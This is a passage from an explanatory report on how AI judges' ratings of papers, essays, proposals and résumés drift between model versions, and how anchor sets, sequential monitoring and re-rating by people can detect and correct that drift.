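Chance can't explain the falls, which were 52 and 53 percentage points after rounding. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. When Guo ran the same version twice on a smaller set of about 24 papers, at most five switched between acceptance and rejection, and with Gemini the switches went in both directions.

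Most models are lenient reviewers, as described in an earlier section, but the newer versions here are stricter than people. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of their initial reviews for the conference. Opus went from accepting far too many papers to accepting too few.

The four-point scale makes the change look more dramatic than it might otherwise. The twenty models in the study gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews of the main sample, so nearly every rating was next to the acceptance line, and a one-point drop was enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection. On a finer scale, the same change in strictness might have lowered the average modestly.

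The versions agreed more closely on which papers were best. Each estimated the percentage of submissions that a paper would beat, and these estimates correlated at 0.73 between Opus 4.6 and 5.5, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. If each version accepted only its own top 30%, the two would agree on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their ordinary ratings. When Guo instead told both versions that about 30% of papers get in, they still disagreed widely, with Opus 4.6 accepting 92% and Opus 5.5 accepting 12%.

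### Finding more faults or judging them more harshly

A stricter version may have noticed more problems, or it may have reacted more harshly to the same ones. Guo separated these possibilities by removing the scores from each version's written critiques and having both versions rate them. On 79 papers, acceptance fell by 51 points from Opus 4.6 to 5.5, and replacing the older critiques with the newer ones accounted for 35 of those points.

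After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, the newer ones listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer ones and 87% of the older ones. Some of the drift may therefore come from more careful reading. Likewise, a new version might rate a hotel lower because it is the first to notice that "quiet once the bar closes" implies noise until then, and that would be an improvement.

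Another 30 points came from how each version turned its critique into a verdict. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of the papers in its full reviews, but only 28% when it rated its own critiques without seeing the papers. It often accepted a paper after writing a critique that would lead it to reject the paper if it saw only the critique. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%. The newer version was also slightly more generous when rating critiques alone, which reduced the total by 14 points.

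### Updates that raise scores

New versions don't always become stricter. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the same 977 essays, marked out of 1,000:

| Earlier and later model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

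All five changes were larger than chance would produce. The biggest was 13% of the scale. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms, its average would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before.

Switching to another company's model can change ratings even more than an update, since the gap between the harshest and most generous models, mentioned earlier, is 219 points. Trained people differ far less in their ratings. On a separate collection of English essays, the two human markers' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

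### Changes in level, order and resolution

An update can also change ratings without changing their average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a model's score as

score = g(w₁ × first quality + w₂ × second quality + … + b)

For a café, the qualities might be coffee and service. The weights w determine how much each one counts, b raises or lowers every total, and g converts the total into a score. An update can change any of these. In this invented example, one model's ratings of three cafés change in three different ways:

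| | Old version | Level changes | Order changes | Resolution is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Café B | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Café C | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Adding a point to each rating corrects the change in level but not the change in order, because the new version's ratings depend on different things and may differ for two cafés that used to tie. In the last column, the scores no longer contain any information about which café is better, and the average shows only the change in level.

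Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three updates to open models that scored research proposals. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, mainly a shift in the overall level of the scores.

Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's, but it gave lower scores to proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and higher scores to those they had rated well. If the new version had only used more of the scale, rescaling could fix the difference, but it also ranked the proposals differently. If a funder had picked the top 30% with each version, 39% of the selection would have changed, compared with about 4% when one version scored the proposals twice.

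Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which its predecessor had not done. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and when it listed defects it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so it failed only at turning its judgments into scores. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model scored code. A company therefore can't rule out this failure by testing a new version on some other task.

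### Telling a changed model from a changed item

Suppose a booking site has a model rate new hotel reviews each month, and the average falls from 7.4 in March to 6.6 in April. The hotels may have become worse, or the model may have become stricter. To tell which, the site can keep an anchor set of 20 old reviews with scores that people have agreed on, and have the model rate them again every month.

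| | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reviews | 7.4 | 6.6 | −0.8 |
| Anchor set | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

The anchor reviews haven't changed, so the model must have become about half a point stricter. The rest of the fall is

−0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3

and reflects a real difference between the hotels reviewed in March and those reviewed in April. The agreed scores add one more piece of information. If people gave the anchor reviews an average of 6.0, the April ratings are at the right level and the March ones were half a point too high.

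This subtraction assumes that the model's standard shifted equally for both groups of reviews, which isn't always true. In the case of Gemma's update, an anchor set of terrible hotels would have made the new version look stricter, and a set of excellent hotels would have made it look more lenient. The anchors need to cover the whole range of quality and resemble the reviews the site receives.

There also need to be enough anchors. If the changes in individual anchors' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change across 20 anchors has a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.22 points, so a fall of half a point is just large enough to detect. With 100 anchors, the standard error is 0.1. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

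Anchors can also partly correct the ratings. Adjusting each version with 100 anchor essays removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, but it reduced the typical error for an individual essay only from 191 points to 160. With ten anchors, the typical error was 167 points. At a pass mark of 600, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

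Zhang and Yang propose a check to help a company decide what to do about a new version, using about 200 ratings of anchor items. If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the model barely separates good items from bad ones, the company should not use the new version for that task. If the two versions' rankings agree less than those from repeated runs of the same version, it should rate everything again or keep the old version. If the order holds but more than 10% of items cross the cut-off for acceptance, it should rescale the scores. They chose these limits after seeing much of their data, but applied them unchanged to two further pairs of models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the check showed a change in the level of the scores, and rescaling reduced the share of proposals on which the versions disagreed about acceptance from 33% to 19%.

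A company has to collect the old model's ratings before the update arrives. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like Sunkavalli's, so Sunkavalli could no longer have used it to rate a new anchor set. Providers can also change the model behind a name without changing the name, so a company should record the date of each rating as well as the model version.

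### Monitoring a model continuously

A company that checks its anchors once a month can compare two averages, but if it checks after every few ratings, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the usual approach of repeating a standard test with a 5% error rate whenever new data arrive. This approach raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

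Li's method works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The gap is the difference between the model's score for an anchor item and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method starts with a wealth of 1, and a bet that the model has become stricter updates it after each anchor rating:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (usual gap − current gap))

If the model hasn't changed, the current gap is sometimes above the usual one and sometimes below it, so the bet is fair. Someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. There are ten such bettors, because each of the five scoring criteria has one betting that the model has become stricter and another betting that it has become more lenient, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 by luck is at most 10%.

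If the model has changed, the wealth starts to grow. Suppose the stake is 1, the usual gap is 0.50 and the gap is now steady at 0.42. Each anchor rating then multiplies the wealth by 1.08, and after 60 ratings the wealth passes 100 and sets off the alarm. Real gaps vary from item to item, which usually makes detection slower.

A second set of bets tests for a fall in the quality of the new items. If only this alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the items. If the anchor alarm also goes off, either earlier or within a set waiting period, the method attributes the change to the model, because a stricter model would set off both alarms. It does so even if the items really get worse at the same time as the model becomes stricter, so someone still has to check the items after correcting the ratings.

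Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers or summaries, using human ratings as the known scores. The method used 200 anchor items and rated one after every five new items. When a different Gemini model replaced the original judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one anchor rating for every 20 items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of text.

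Using too few anchors can also make the method misidentify why ratings changed. In another test, Li made the judge abruptly harsher and again used only 50 anchors. The method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for falling quality went off long before the anchor alarm. A large booking site could collect enough anchor ratings to avoid this, but a recruiter with 40 applicants a month could not and would do better to rate the anchor set once before each batch.

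### When human standards drift

An anchor set relies on human scores, and people's standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. Voters can pick the better answer, call a tie or declare both bad. The analysis used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024.

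For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People had become harder to satisfy. They still agreed about which answer was better, though, as the better model of a pair won the same proportion of the remaining decisive votes throughout 2024.

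A change in who was voting doesn't explain this. Among people who voted over at least a month, the same person's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Later newcomers were also harsher on their first vote than earlier ones. Voters probably became harsher because better models kept appearing and they came to expect more.

Voters may also have learned to ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues could not read the questions, but they had labels for language, topic and difficulty. The rise was nearly as large after they adjusted for these labels, and it was 1.30 points a month for short, easy questions in English, so harder questions probably explain only a small part of the rise.

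Drift in human standards can make a stable model look as if it has changed. Suppose a model always gives a fixed set of hotel reviews an average of 6.0, which matched people's average in 2024. If a new group of people gives the same reviews an average of 5.5 in 2026, the model will appear half a point too lenient. Continuing to compare the model with the 2024 scores avoids this confusion, but those scores may reflect standards that guests no longer hold. For example, a hotel with slow internet might have deserved a 7 by the old standard but only a 5 now.

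The solution is to have people re-rate some old items whenever they score new ones. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by using votes on other models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Drift in ratings of people, products and services

Most of this evidence concerns essays, scientific papers and model outputs, where the text itself is judged. Ratings of people, objects and services could drift less, because descriptions of them state facts, such as a broken shower, that may be easier to rate consistently.

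Studies of résumé ratings come closest to testing how models rate descriptions of people. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models assessed the same résumés, and their final judgments were not unanimous for 39% of them. GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than GPT-5.2 for content, structure and language, but structure and language concern the writing more than the applicant. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), résumé ratings changed significantly across repeated runs in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, compared with about two expected by chance. Gemini's slow model also rated an underqualified applicant nearly 30 points lower than its fast model did.

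For services, the baseball study described earlier found a small difference between model versions. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 estimated fans' scores about a quarter of a point lower than GPT-4.1 did, on a scale from 0 to 10. That difference is much smaller than the largest shift on essays, but it comes from a single pair of models.

A direct test could use the student profiles from earlier in this report, along with product and hotel descriptions written to known levels of quality. Successive versions of several models would rate each one repeatedly, in a fresh conversation each time, to measure how much scores vary by chance. The same models would then rate each description after ten excellent ones, after ten terrible ones, and with an earlier score of 3 or 9 left in the prompt. People would need to rate the descriptions at the start and again a year later, to show whether their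 standards had changed.
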